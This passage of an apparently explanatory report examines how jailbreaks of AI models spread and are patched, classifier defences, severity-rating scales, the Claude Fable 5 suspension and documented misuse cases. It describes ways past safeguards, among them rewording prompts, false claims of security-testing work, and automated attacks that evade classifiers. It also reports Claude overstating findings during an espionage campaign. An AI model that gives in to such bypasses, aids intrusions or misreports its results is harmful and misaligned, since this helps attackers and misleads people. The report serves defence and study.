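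FAR.AI's tests of July 2026 fit this explanation, since many of the expert's combinations of techniques worked on both Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, but none was universal against Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. When Timm and colleagues measured the effect of individual techniques, they found that some raised the success rate on both less well-defended models in every subject area, while others helped only with particular models or subjects. If a jailbreak works on one weakly defended model, it is therefore reasonable to guess that it will work on another, but its success is much weaker evidence that it will work on a well-defended one.

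### What a patch involves

To close a jailbreak, a developer first has to know it exists. Someone may report it, or the developer may notice it while monitoring conversations. *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) suggests that monitoring is most useful if well-meaning users find most jailbreaks and use much the same techniques as malicious ones. A criminal who keeps a new technique private and uses it rarely could go unnoticed for a long time.

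The developer then has to reproduce the problem, partly because the cause may not be what it seems. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a red-teamer who seemed to have found a universal jailbreak against Anthropic's new classifiers. The classifiers had flagged the harmful answers correctly, but a fault in the surrounding software, which retraining the classifiers would not have fixed, let users receive up to 128 more tokens after the flag.

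If the safeguard did fail, the developer turns the jailbreak into training examples. It can use them to train the model to refuse, or to retrain a separate classifier, which leaves the model unchanged. Training the model may affect its answers to harmless requests and usually requires broader testing.

The developer next needs to check that the patch doesn't block too many legitimate users. Because harmful requests are rare, even an accurate classifier can block far more harmless requests than harmful ones. Suppose ten in every million requests are harmful, and a classifier catches 95 per cent of them but wrongly blocks 0.1 per cent of the rest. It will stop nine or ten harmful requests and about 1,000 harmless ones, so about 99 per cent of the requests it blocks will be harmless. A developer in a hurry could make the classifier stricter, but most of the additional requests it blocked would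 be harmless too.

Developers can check whether a new safeguard would block legitimate users by running it on real traffic without letting it block anything, then counting what it would have blocked. Anthropic did this from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026 with the system described in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026). An urgent patch might get a much shorter trial than this entirely new system did, with a greater risk of blocking legitimate users.

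Finally, the developer has to release the patch everywhere the model is available. Shen and colleagues' tests included prompts collected as late as December 2023, so the March version of GPT-3.5 was apparently still available and still vulnerable after OpenAI had released a more resistant version.

Speed matters most when a jailbreak is spreading quickly. If one person starts using it and the number of users doubles every *d* days, then after *T* days there are

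$$N(T) = 2^{\,T/d}$$

If a jailbreak starts with one user and the number doubles every three days, 32 people are using it after 15 days and 1,024 after 30. Patching it at 15 days instead of 30 therefore means 97 per cent fewer users at the time of the patch. The small families in the 2023 data never grew like this, so the calculation applies only to the few jailbreaks that catch on.

Some fixes are quick. OpenAI supplied updated versions of GPT-6.2 Astra within a week of SecureBio's first findings, but it had not yet released the model, and SecureBio had reported the problem privately. A fix after release may take longer, because the developer has to find the jailbreak among millions of ordinary conversations and avoid disrupting users.

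### The wording and the mechanism

A patch that detects one jailbreak prompt may not fix the weakness that the prompt exploits. The November 2023 version of GPT-3.5 seems to have had this problem. It answered forbidden questions 10.3 per cent of the time when they came with a jailbreak prompt, and 41.6 per cent of the time when they came without one. It also refused to answer 1 + 1 when the question came with one of the blocked prompts. Shen and colleagues suspect that OpenAI had added an undisclosed safeguard that detected the prompts. If so, the safeguard was responding to the jailbreak's wording rather than to the harm in the request.

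Small changes to a prompt's wording were enough to get around the patch. When the researchers altered 10 per cent of the words, the best prompt's success rate rose from 47.7 to 85.7 per cent. Across all the prompts, fewer than ten rewordings were usually enough to beat the original success rate. The patch was also less effective against less popular jailbreaks. In a sample of 129 prompts from the smaller families, three still worked more than 80 per cent of the time.

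In 2026, Timm and colleagues also assumed that developers would have patched the exact wording of the best-known published prompts, so they adapted most of their techniques instead of copying them. They did not test the original prompts, so their results don't show how many would still have worked. But the number of successes on Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro shows that the mechanisms behind the published prompts were still effective.

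A new version can also fix a weakness in one area and leave others open. Grok 4.5 no longer had the universal biology jailbreaks that the expert found on Grok 4.3. In the other four areas, it had about as many universal jailbreaks as Grok 4.3, or more. A biology classifier could explain this pattern, but so could several other changes.

Some jailbreaks are hard to close because they exploit abilities the model needs for ordinary work, such as reading encoded text or learning from examples. Developers can try to recognise more of these exploits, but they can't list them all.

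### How much one example can teach

Peng and colleagues tested whether a developer could block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing just one example. They used six known strategies against GPT-4o and two smaller open-weight models, each protected by a classifier that screened requests. The researchers took one successful example of each strategy and had a language model write 1,000 variants of it, covering different harmful requests. They then retrained the classifier on the variants together with harmless requests.

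The attack success rate fell by 99.6 per cent for new attacks that used the same strategies, and by 93.6 per cent for altered versions of those strategies that the classifier had not seen in training. When the researchers trained the classifier only on the original examples, repeated to reach the same number, attacks succeeded 12 per cent of the time on average. When they used all the variants of those examples, the rate was about 1.3 per cent.

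They also had a language model write text filters that blocked requests matching certain patterns. The filters cut successful attacks like the example more than 15-fold, but did much worse on the altered versions. Rewording exposed the same weakness in GPT-3.5.

The retrained classifier refused only slightly more harmless requests than the original. Peng and colleagues caution that the increase may be small partly because they took the harmless requests for training and testing from the same collection of conversations, which the original classifier had probably never seen.

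The results show how much protection a developer can get from one example, but not how long it would take to find that example or release the patch. The researchers also chose the altered versions in advance, whereas a real attacker would keep changing the jailbreak until something worked. Peng and colleagues note that attackers had publicly broken many earlier defences within hours of release. If attackers need only hours to adapt, a developer has to keep finding new examples and releasing new patches.

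Rapid patching also depends on developers having time to respond. Someone who needs a model's help for weeks may lose access to a jailbreak before finishing, but a patch comes too late if a single answer has already given an attacker what they needed. Monitoring may catch a new jailbreak before anyone uses it for something dangerous if people first try it on trivial requests, such as getting the model to swear.

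### Paying people to report jailbreaks

A bug bounty pays people to report a weakness to the developer instead of publishing or using it. Anthropic used HackerOne, a company that runs such programmes, to invite 405 people, including experienced red-teamers, to attack a prototype of its 2025 classifiers. It offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, depending on how many of ten dangerous questions the participant got the model to answer.

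Even a partly successful submission is useful, because the developer can turn it into training data or a test. Cunningham and colleagues tested later classifiers on about 7,000 exchanges from human red-teamers whose work had never gone into training. Zhu and colleagues included bounty submissions among the jailbreaks they used to measure the jailbreak tax. But a bounty attracts only people who are willing to report what they find, and participants work on the questions the company sets, which may not cover what a criminal wants.

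Researchers outside the companies can report jailbreaks too, though developers don't always reply. Shen and colleagues reported their results to OpenAI, ZhipuAI, Databricks and LMSYS. Only LMSYS had acknowledged the report by the time they submitted their paper. AISI works more closely with developers. Davies described finding and reporting attacks on OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, and on Anthropic's classifiers, and helping the companies fix them.

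In July 2026, the pseudonymous jailbreaker Pliny the Liberator claimed to have a universal jailbreak but withheld it. The claim is unverified and should not count as evidence that such a jailbreak exists. Withholding a real universal jailbreak would stop it from spreading, but anyone else who discovered the same weakness could still use it unless the finder had told the developer privately.

### More hours for experts

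The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) in December 2025, gives the clearest sign that defences have improved. AISI had found a universal jailbreak in every system it tested, but some took far more work than others. For requests involving biological misuse, an expert needed about 10 minutes to jailbreak one leading system and more than seven hours, roughly 40 times as long, to jailbreak another released six months later.

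The expert used an already public jailbreak on the first system but had to develop a new one for the second, so the increase partly reflects the extra work of developing a jailbreak. This suggests that copying a known prompt was no longer enough for these requests.

The comparison covers only two systems, and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) doesn't say whether the same company made both. Davies called expert time a "pretty rough metric". The comparison also counted how often the models complied with harmful requests, but AISI cautions in *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* that this doesn't show whether the information was accurate or whether a novice could have used it.

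Seven hours is also only the time it took to find the jailbreak. If the expert had posted it online, someone else could have used it within minutes. Stronger safeguards make new jailbreaks rarer, but the developer still has to close each one quickly once it becomes public.

Progress was uneven. Davies put the time needed to jailbreak recent systems from different companies at about 30 minutes to five hours. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found that some systems still fell to basic, widely available jailbreaks. Safeguards could also be patchy within a single subject, with a model answering some harmful requests without a jailbreak. AISI points to investment and companies' decisions about which systems to protect as reasons for these differences. It adds that subjects with few legitimate uses are easier to defend because a strict classifier inconveniences fewer people.

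### Classifiers trained from written rules

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are among the safeguards that AISI credits for this progress. Their training starts with a constitution, a set of plain-language rules about what the system should allow and block. For chemical weapons, the rules allow explanations of school chemistry and block help with obtaining restricted chemicals. A language model without refusal training writes example requests and answers for each rule. Anthropic then translates and rewords these, combines them with known jailbreak techniques, and trains the classifiers on the results. To cover a new danger, Anthropic can change the rules and generate new examples.

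The 2025 design had one classifier for requests and another for answers. After every token, the answer classifier scored how likely the whole answer was to be harmful, and stopped the answer if the score passed a threshold. Users therefore didn't have to wait for a check on the complete text.

Participants in the bounty programme spent more than 3,000 hours attacking the prototype (Sharma and colleagues' central estimate is 4,720). None got answers to all ten questions with even half the detail that an unprotected model would give, but the prototype also refused far too many harmless requests. Anthropic then trained a more practical version and tested it on automated attacks instead, of which it blocked over 95 per cent. This version increased refusals on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points and the cost of running the model by 23.7 per cent. The evidence that refusals and running costs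 can be kept acceptable therefore comes from a different version than the one people attacked for thousands of hours.

Further testing found weaknesses in the two-classifier design. Cunningham and colleagues counted a weakness as high-risk if it drew out answers at least half as detailed as an unprotected model's on more than five of eight dangerous questions. Red-teamers found 13 such weaknesses, four of which worked on all eight questions. A major cause was that the answer classifier could not see the question, so it could miss an answer whose meaning was clear only alongside it. Attacks of this general type can make the model less useful to the attacker. Two of them cut Claude Opus 4's score on GPQA, the graduate-level science test, from 74.2 per cent to 32.3 and 49 per cent.

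Anthropic's solution was an exchange classifier, which checks the answer together with the request. It was more robust but cost 50 per cent more to run than the two older classifiers. To save money, the next version used a small classifier to screen every exchange and sent only suspicious ones to a larger classifier. Many false alarms from the small classifier were acceptable because an alarm led to a second check rather than a refusal.

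The final version replaced the small classifier with a linear probe. As a model processes text, it produces long lists of numbers called activations. The probe multiplies each number by a weight learned in training and adds the results to get a harm score. Since the model has already computed the activations, the probe needs almost no extra computation. For one open-weight model with 27 billion parameters, Cunningham and colleagues calculate that a probe would take about 377,000 operations per token, compared with 8 billion for a small separate classifier.

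Training the probe is harder than running it, because a harmful answer may begin with several harmless sentences. If training penalised the probe equally at every token, it would learn to be suspicious of those sentences wherever they appeared. Cunningham and colleagues instead average the probe's score *z* over 16 tokens and weight the errors unequally:

$$\bar z_t = \frac{1}{16}\sum_{k=0}^{15} z_{t-k} \qquad\qquad w_t = \frac{e^{\bar z_t}}{\sum_s e^{\bar z_s}}$$

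Here *w* is the share of the training penalty that falls on token *t*. Averaging keeps one odd word from triggering an alarm. The weights put most of the penalty on the tokens with the highest scores, so the penalty is small when the probe treats a harmless opening as harmless and large when it confidently flags a harmless conversation.

In use, the probe passes about 5.5 per cent of traffic to a separate classifier, and the system combines their scores. The probe and classifier make less similar mistakes than two separate classifiers do, which partly addresses the worry that one disguised request might fool every layer of defence.

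| System | Computing cost (older design = 100) | High-risk weaknesses found | Weaknesses per 1,000 attempts | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older design | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.019 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.009 | 0.038% |
| Two classifiers in sequence | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.009 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.005 | 0.050% |

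The most convincing result is the reduction in compute. The final system uses about a fortieth as much as the exchange classifier, so a company has much less reason to leave a model unprotected. The improvement in refusals is smaller than it first appears. Cunningham and colleagues compare their refusal rate of 0.05 per cent with the 0.38 per cent from 2025, but their own version of the older design had a rate of only 0.073 per cent.

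The gain in robustness is less certain, because the last row is based on a single weakness. If the final system had been no better than the older design, testers would have found an average of 3.7 weaknesses in 198,000 attempts, and one or none about 12 per cent of the time. The evidence is stronger for the three newer systems combined, which had 8 weaknesses in 993,000 attempts, less than half the old rate. That comparison is still imperfect, because the systems protected different models and Anthropic changed the questions and the payments partway through.

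In about 1,736 hours of attacks on the final system, nobody found a jailbreak that worked on all eight questions. Participants had not found one for the previous system either, but experts outside the bounty programme later did, with considerable effort and automated tools. An unclaimed bounty therefore shows that a jailbreak is hard to find, but one may still exist.

Four months after that paper, Zhu and colleagues reported that an automated optimisation attack had evaded Anthropic's deployed classifiers on 92 to 100 per cent of test queries, depending on which of three models the classifiers were protecting. The test used only 25 harmful biology prompts and measured whether the classifier blocked the exchange, not whether the answer would have helped anyone, but the evasion rate is far too high to dismiss as chance. For the most dangerous requests, the classifiers stop people who copy jailbreaks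 from a website, but not everyone with the skill and resources to run an automated search. Davies has seen attackers improve after every advance in defence, and expects attacks to become more complex.

### Copies that nobody can patch

These defences work only while the developer runs the model. Once people have downloaded an open-weight model, the developer can publish a safer version but can't make anyone install it or delete the old one. Someone who strips the safeguards from their copy therefore has to do it only once. According to the summary of Davies' talk, open-weight models are 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones.

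The most promising safeguard for such models is to remove dangerous material from their training data, so that they never learn it. AISI reports early evidence that this can prevent some harmful abilities while preserving useful ones, though it is unclear how precisely developers can do it. Closed models can have a milder form of the same problem if the company lets customers fine-tune them or use them without some safeguards.

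How much this matters depends on how far open-weight models trail the best closed ones. In December 2025, AISI estimated the gap at four to eight months, based on other organisations' data, and said it had narrowed over two years. The estimate covers general performance, so the delay for a particular skill, such as building exploits, could be longer or shorter. Reaching a given level of ability also tends to get cheaper, so more developers can do it over time, including some with weaker safeguards.

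Safeguards on the leading closed models therefore mostly give defenders time. AISI calls the period before a dangerous ability becomes widely available an "adaptation buffer", during which defenders can repair software, strengthen rules and prepare in other ways. If the buffer lasts four to eight months, a public jailbreak that stays open for one month uses up an eighth to a quarter of it.

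## The Claude Fable 5 suspension and the rating of jailbreak severity

In June 2026, Claude Fable 5 was taken off the market for 19 days after a reported jailbreak. Anthropic had released the frontier model to the public on 9 June, alongside Mythos 5, the restricted version for trusted defenders. Researchers at Amazon found a way past Fable 5's safeguards, and the US government learned of their report. On 12 June, the government placed export controls on both models, citing national security.

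The controls barred foreign nationals from using either model, wherever they lived. According to Tom's Hardware, this included Anthropic's non-citizen staff. The order took effect immediately. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. On 26 June the government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls. Fable 5 returned the next day.

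Export controls were an awkward tool for this problem, because a jailbreak works just as well for an American criminal as for a foreign one. They make more sense if the government's main worry was foreign states. The controls also took Mythos 5 away from defenders, even though the Amazon report was about Fable 5's safeguards.

### What the bypass unlocked

According to Anthropic, the Amazon researchers prompted Fable 5 into identifying several software vulnerabilities. In one case, it also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. The dispute is about whether this gave an attacker anything new.

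Anthropic concluded that the technique exposed none of the cyber abilities that set Mythos-class models apart, and only gave access to routine defensive work. When the company tested weaker models, several found the same vulnerabilities, including its own Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.7. All eight models it tried on the exploit demonstration could reproduce it, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5.

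The government treated the report as a matter of national security. When it partly restored Mythos 5, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that weeks of negotiations had yielded "significant progress" and noted the company's commitment to work with the government on standards for security assessments. His remarks concern the terms of the models' return and don't establish how dangerous the bypass was.

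The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, examined Fable 5's safeguards before and after Anthropic changed them. By Anthropic's summary, CAISI's researchers agree that both versions are "extraordinarily strong", but safeguards that are strong in general can still have one serious vulnerability.

Anthropic had an interest in calling the bypass minor because its newest product was off the market. Amazon, which helped review the evidence, also had a stake because it sells Anthropic's models through its cloud service.

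Comparing Fable 5 with weaker models is the right way to measure uplift, but Anthropic published only its conclusion, without the number of vulnerabilities, the prompts or the number of attempts each model needed. The prompts matter because finding a flaw is much easier when the prompt points to the faulty code than when the model has to search a whole program. Without the number of attempts, readers can't tell how reliably a model does what it "could" do. Opus 4.6, for example, could build working exploits in Anthropic's earlier Firefox test but very seldom did.

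The researchers' technique might also have been able to obtain more than they did, so their results don't establish its limits. One could test this by using the technique to request things that only a Mythos-class model can do. Anthropic says that the technique did not expose such abilities, but its post doesn't describe a test of this kind.

*FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard* reports that FAR.AI's July test found no universal jailbreak of Fable 5, which is reassuring about the model in general. But FAR.AI ran the test after Anthropic had strengthened the safeguards, and nobody had claimed that the Amazon technique was universal.

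### The safety margin

Anthropic's defence depends on the safety margin, the band of probably harmless requests that Fable 5's classifiers deliberately block. In July, Anthropic published the four categories into which it wants the classifiers to sort cyber requests:

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Benign | Debugging, installing patches, analysing existing malware | Allow, though the margin catches some by mistake |
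| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other models can find | Allow many, but block a large fraction as a safety margin |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, developing exploits, finding flaws that other models can't | Block until Anthropic can limit access to trusted users |
| Prohibited | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block |

("Dual use" means that both attackers and defenders need the help.)

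To see how a safety margin limits jailbreaks, suppose a classifier scores every request for harm from 0 to 100, and the requests the developer most wants to stop score at least 70. The developer could block every request that scores 70 or more. With a safety margin, it blocks every request that scores 40 or more.

Suppose a user finds a way of wording requests that lowers their scores by 25 points. A request for ransomware falls from 90 to 65, which would get past the first threshold but not the second. A request to look for ordinary flaws in a program falls from 50 to 25 and gets through. The user has evaded the classifier, but only to get help that the developer would have been fairly happy to give.

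Anthropic calls this a minor jailbreak. A narrow harmful jailbreak, unlike a universal one, unlocks only one kind of dangerous help. When Fable 5 returned, Anthropic considered every jailbreak reported by then to be minor and said that nobody had found a universal one.

At least one of Amazon's results, the exploit demonstration, arguably lay beyond the margin. Anthropic's table of categories makes an exception for finding flaws that other models can find, but none for exploits. Anthropic lists exploit development as high-risk and explains that it blocks the automatic generation of exploits because attackers can build on published flaws. It could reply that a demonstration that Haiku 4.5 can write is harmless in practice. That may well be true, but the judgement would then depend on the comparison with weaker models and not on the margin.

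A margin also helps only against jailbreaks that lower the score by a limited amount. If the classifier can't decode a disguised request at all, a request that would otherwise score 90 might score close to zero, and no tolerable margin would be wide enough to catch it.

### The new classifier and its price

Anthropic worked with the government on a classifier aimed at the behaviour described in the Amazon report. It blocks the reported technique in over 99 per cent of cases. Anthropic says that in the remaining cases the model may give some information, but not enough detail to help an attacker.

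That figure applies to one technique, and the post gives no success rate for altered versions of it. Even with the original technique, if each attempt had an independent 1 per cent chance of success, someone who tried 100 times would have a 63 per cent chance of getting through at least once. The risk would then depend on whether Anthropic is right that those answers are too vague to use.

The new classifier flags programmers' harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, though Anthropic did not say how much more often. The Decoder notes that users had already complained that Fable 5 was too restrictive when it first came out.

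Fable 5 passes each blocked request to Opus 4.8, one of the models that Anthropic says could find the same vulnerabilities. A user who triggers the new classifier may therefore still get the same answer, unless Opus 4.8's own safeguards block the request. If the bypass unlocked nothing new, blocking it prevented very little misuse. The change then made the model worse for legitimate users, and its main benefit was to get the model back on the market. If blocking the bypass did prevent misuse, the bypass was more serious than Anthropic says. The best argument for the fix is probably that the reported results were harmless but the same technique might have led to worse ones.

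### Anthropic's severity scale

Anthropic argued that the episode had exposed a lack of shared standards. Developers had no agreed way to decide which jailbreaks to fix first, and governments had no agreed point at which to act. In early July it published a draft scale, Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS), which scores a jailbreak on four axes:

- **Capability gain** is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools they already have. The top score, 4, is for help at the level of an expert, or help that greatly speeds up experts, with severe consequences if misused.
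- **Breadth** is how many different targets or kinds of attack the technique works on. A technique that works on a single vulnerability scores zero.
- **Ease of weaponization** is how little effort and skill with language models someone needs to turn the technique into a working attack, once they have the recipe.
- **Discoverability** is how easily an attacker can get the recipe. A public technique gets full marks. One that takes months of specialist work, or that a trusted person keeps confidential, can score zero.

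The scores add up to a provisional level from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical). If *G*, *B*, *W* and *D* are the four scores in the order above, and *f* converts a total into a level, the rule is

$$\text{CJS} \;\ge\; f(G+B+W+D)\ \text{ if } G>0, \qquad \text{CJS}=0\ \text{ if } G=0$$

The formula uses an "at least" sign because people can raise the level if they think the formula understates the danger, but can't lower it. They might raise it if a jailbreak exploits a capability that will take a long time to safeguard, or if a single output is alarming enough by itself.

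An attack needs all of these things at once, so their values would normally be multiplied. Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the last. If each point on an axis also stands for a severalfold increase, adding points is equivalent to multiplying the quantities they represent, just as with logarithms. Addition fails when a jailbreak gives an attacker no advantage. The true product is then zero, but the jailbreak would still score points for being famous and easy, so scoring has to stop when capability gain is zero.

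Anthropic's Log4Shell example depends on this rule. In December 2021, a jailbreak that led a model to the flaw would have scored high on capability gain, so the other three scores would also have counted. Today the same jailbreak would score zero on capability gain, and scoring would stop at CJS-0, even if anyone could find the jailbreak and make it work on the first try.

The example also shows why people need to be able to raise the calculated severity level. If the 2021 jailbreak had worked only on Log4Shell, it would have scored zero for breadth, even though Log4Shell was among the most dangerous flaws in years. Anthropic's draft lists a new and critical flaw in widely used software as a reason to raise the level.

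The same rule would apply to the Amazon bypass. If weaker models could do everything that Fable 5 did, the bypass had a capability gain of zero and a level of CJS-0. Within days of regaining its model, Anthropic proposed a scale that would probably give the lowest rating to the jailbreak behind the suspension. That is a reason for caution, but it doesn't make the principle wrong, and outsiders who have the prompts can easily repeat the comparison.

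Rating a jailbreak quickly enough is a harder problem. The government acted three days after Fable 5's release, while Anthropic and its partners spent about two weeks reviewing the evidence. A severity scale could influence such a decision only if someone other than the developer could run the same requests on rival models within hours.

Anthropic has promised to start putting preliminary protections in place as soon as it confirms a jailbreak of the most severe class. It gives the example of a jailbreak that attackers are already using to devastate power grids or banks. It has also created a team to watch its main reporting channels around the clock. These measures are meant for fixing jailbreaks, and neither they nor the CJS levels specify when a developer should withdraw a model.

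Severity ratings for software flaws leave a similar gap. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* compares the proposal with three older systems for assessing such flaws. The best known, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), rates how severe a flaw is. The security industry later added EPSS to estimate how likely attackers are to exploit it, and SSVC to help organisations decide what to do. If the comparison holds, a severity score for jailbreaks will not be enough for a government deciding whether to suspend a model.

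### The Frontier Model Forum's version

In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum published version 1.0 of its own Jailbreak Rating Framework. It invited comments until 21 December and advised against relying on the framework in the meantime, according to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*. The two scales are very similar:

| | Anthropic, July 2026 | Frontier Model Forum, November 2026 |
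|---|---|---|
| What the attacker gains | Capability gain, breadth | Capability gain, capability scope |
| How easily it leads to an attack | Ease of weaponization, discoverability | Ease of deployment, ease of discovery |
| Top score for capability gain | 4: expert-level help with severe consequences | 3: about as capable as the model without safeguards |
| Top score for ease of use | Little effort or skill with language models | A novice can automate an attack with little effort |
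| Overall result | CJS-0 to CJS-4 | Low to critical |

The resemblance may not be a coincidence. Anthropic said in June that it was drafting a common standard with Amazon, Microsoft and Google, and all four were among the Frontier Model Forum's six members that month. Tom's Hardware could not confirm that Anthropic had helped to write the Forum's version. Either way, the framework will be used to judge the safeguards of the companies behind it.

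The Forum gives its top score for capability gain, a three, to a jailbreak that recovers the model's full abilities, meaning one with almost no jailbreak tax. Zhu and colleagues found that this tax shrinks as models improve, so more jailbreaks of future models may qualify. But the bottom score on the same axis depends on how the model compares with other tools. Fully unlocking a mediocre model could therefore seem to deserve both a three, because it recovers everything the model can do, and a zero, because other tools do it better. The zero should apply, since the scale is about what a jailbreak adds to existing means, but an explicit rule would help the framework's users.

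Tom's Hardware illustrates the zero score with a denial-of-service attack, which floods a website with traffic until it stops working. Criminals already sell such attacks, so a jailbreak that provides one scores zero for capability gain. A better attack than those on sale would score higher. Anthropic puts denial of service in its prohibited category, so a jailbreak can unlock something that a developer forbids outright and still get the lowest severity rating. The Forum says developers should handle such cases through their usage policies and ordinary security ratings.

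### What the scales leave out

Both scales rate a technique regardless of where someone uses it. A jailbroken chatbot can only produce text, while a jailbroken agent with access to a company's files can copy or delete them. Kumari reports Microsoft's view that people should judge an incident by its consequences, such as unauthorised access, rather than by the technique alone. A company could use either scale to decide which jailbreaks to fix first, and the consequences to decide how to respond to an attack.

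Neither scale has a separate score for how many companies' models a jailbreak affects. A rival system, 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation*, does:

$$\text{score} = 10\,(0.25V + 0.15M + 0.30R + 0.30F)$$

*V* is the share of companies affected, *M* the share of models, *R* the share of subjects to which someone can adapt the technique, and *F* the average fidelity of the output. In 0DIN's example, a jailbreak affects three of five companies and seven of ten models, adapts to two of three subjects and has 80 per cent fidelity, which gives a score of 6.95. If it affected only one company and two models, it would score 5.2. The spread across companies matters because each has to fix the problem separately. But none of the four terms measures uplift, so a widespread jailbreak that produces useless information could outscore a narrow one that produces a dangerous exploit.

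Several minor jailbreaks used together are harder to rate. Suppose an attack has four stages, and an attacker has a narrow jailbreak for each. If separate existing tools can already do each stage, all four jailbreaks score zero for capability gain. But a model that can do all four stages may be able to run the whole attack without help, which none of those tools can do. Anthropic's draft allows a higher level for jailbreaks that become materially worse in combination with other unfixed ones. That helps only if someone notices the connection, and developers have the least reason to look closely at findings they have marked as informational. On the Forum's scale, capability gain also limits the overall rating, so the problem may be worse there.

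A narrow jailbreak can matter more than its breadth suggests. In the earlier calculation for a 32-step task, filling a single gap turned likely failure into likely success. A jailbreak for the one missing step would be very valuable to an attacker who already has help with the other 31, but it could score zero for breadth on both scales.

Both scales cover only cyber misuse, and their largest omission is biology. The Frontier Model Forum's *Publications* page lists separate papers on biological thresholds, tests and safeguards. Gray Swan measures how often models' biological and chemical safeguards fail, but not how much a failure helps the attacker.

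The cyber axes would not work well for biology. Anthropic's scale gives more weight to help that speeds up experts than to help that is useful only to novices. But a main fear in biology is that a model will enable people with basic training to make a known weapon, so the same rule could underrate the jailbreaks that developers most want to stop. Ease of weaponization would also measure the wrong thing, because it concerns skill with language models, while most of the difficulty in making a biological weapon is in the laboratory work.

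The baseline is also harder to measure for biology than for software. Anthropic could run eight models on the same software flaw and see which produced a working demonstration. But to find out whether a jailbroken model's biological advice is better than a textbook's, researchers may need a trial with human participants, which they can't safely run for the most dangerous tasks.

Secrecy makes it even harder for outsiders to check severity ratings. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, an AI Frontiers article by people who have reported jailbreaks, contrasts Anthropic's open channel for cyber jailbreaks, which pays nothing, with its closed programme for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear ones. It attributes the difference to outside pressure after the suspension rather than to the severity of the risks. Another possible reason is that publishing a biological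 jailbreak could spread dangerous information, which patching the model would not undo. But under a closed programme, few people outside the company can check a developer's claim that a biological jailbreak is minor.

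## What misuse has occurred, and how much the models added

Severity scales estimate what an attacker could do with a jailbreak. Developers also publish accounts of how attackers have used their models. Each case raises the same issues of capability, bypass, uplift and execution. Uplift is usually the hardest to judge because nobody can observe what the attacker would have done without the model.

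Most of the detailed cases come from Anthropic, which can examine how people use Claude but sees little of what they do elsewhere. It also chooses which cases to publish.

### An espionage campaign run largely by agents

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a group using Claude Code, its programming agent, to break into organisations' computers. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) calls the group GTG-1002 and describes it as Chinese state-sponsored. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

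The operators picked the targets and built software that divided each attack into small technical tasks for separate copies of Claude. Anthropic estimates that the model did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work. People stepped in at a few points, for example to approve the move from exploring a network to attacking it. In one sequence, Claude spent 1 to 4 hours finding and exploiting a weakness, and an operator spent 2 to 10 minutes reviewing the results.

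The operators got past Claude's refusals by claiming to work for legitimate security firms that were testing defences. Each task also looked legitimate by itself. Monitoring eventually detected the sustained activity, but only after several victims had lost data. Over the next ten days, Anthropic banned the accounts as it identified them.

The group relied overwhelmingly on free tools that security testers already use. The new ability was to operate those tools in sequence, for days, with little supervision. Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, later gave GTG-1002 the maximum score on Anthropic's scale of risk from AI-assisted attackers, although it had used only 30 techniques from a standard catalogue, fewer than several accounts that they rated low-risk. A safeguard that looked only for unusual techniques would probably not have singled out this group.

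A state-sponsored group could presumably have carried out the same intrusions by hand, so the model mainly saved labour. If people do only 10 to 20 per cent of the work, the same staff can run five to ten times as many operations. The real gain was probably smaller, because Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes reported passwords that didn't work, so the operators had to check everything. If checking doubled their work, they could run only 2.5 to five times as many operations.

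### Theft and extortion

A model may give a criminal with few skills a new ability as well as save them time. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2025) describes someone with only basic coding skills who sold AI-generated ransomware. Without a model, this person would probably have needed to hire a programmer or buy the software. The sales also supplied ransomware to criminals who may never have used a model themselves.

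A later edition, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), covers December 2025 to August 2026 and describes thefts on a much larger scale. Several of the thieves were suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding money not to publish it. One affiliate broke into a software company and used that access to take data belonging to about 200 of its customers. The affiliate also copied more than 2,100 sets of login tokens, covering over 40 organisations, in about 34 hours. AI agents did nearly all the work. In another attack, the thieves used one stolen token to take full control of a victim's cloud systems in roughly three hours.

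Anthropic acknowledges that criminals were already searching the internet for openings like these before AI, but argues that AI has made the thefts larger and more severe. It also says that operators very often didn't understand the systems they had entered and left the details to the model. If so, the model gave them skill as well as speed. The case for uplift is strong but incomplete, because ShinyHunters was already known for large thefts and there is no record of how these affiliates would have done without the model.

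The thieves also made account bans less effective by stealing their victims' keys for paid AI services and using them to run further attacks, in one case for about three weeks. The victim paid for the computing, and the activity appeared to come from a legitimate customer. A developer can cancel a stolen key, but only after noticing that someone other than the customer is using it.

None of these attacks involved Fable or Mythos models, so none of them required the jump in exploit-building ability that alarmed developers in April 2026.

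### Violence and weapons

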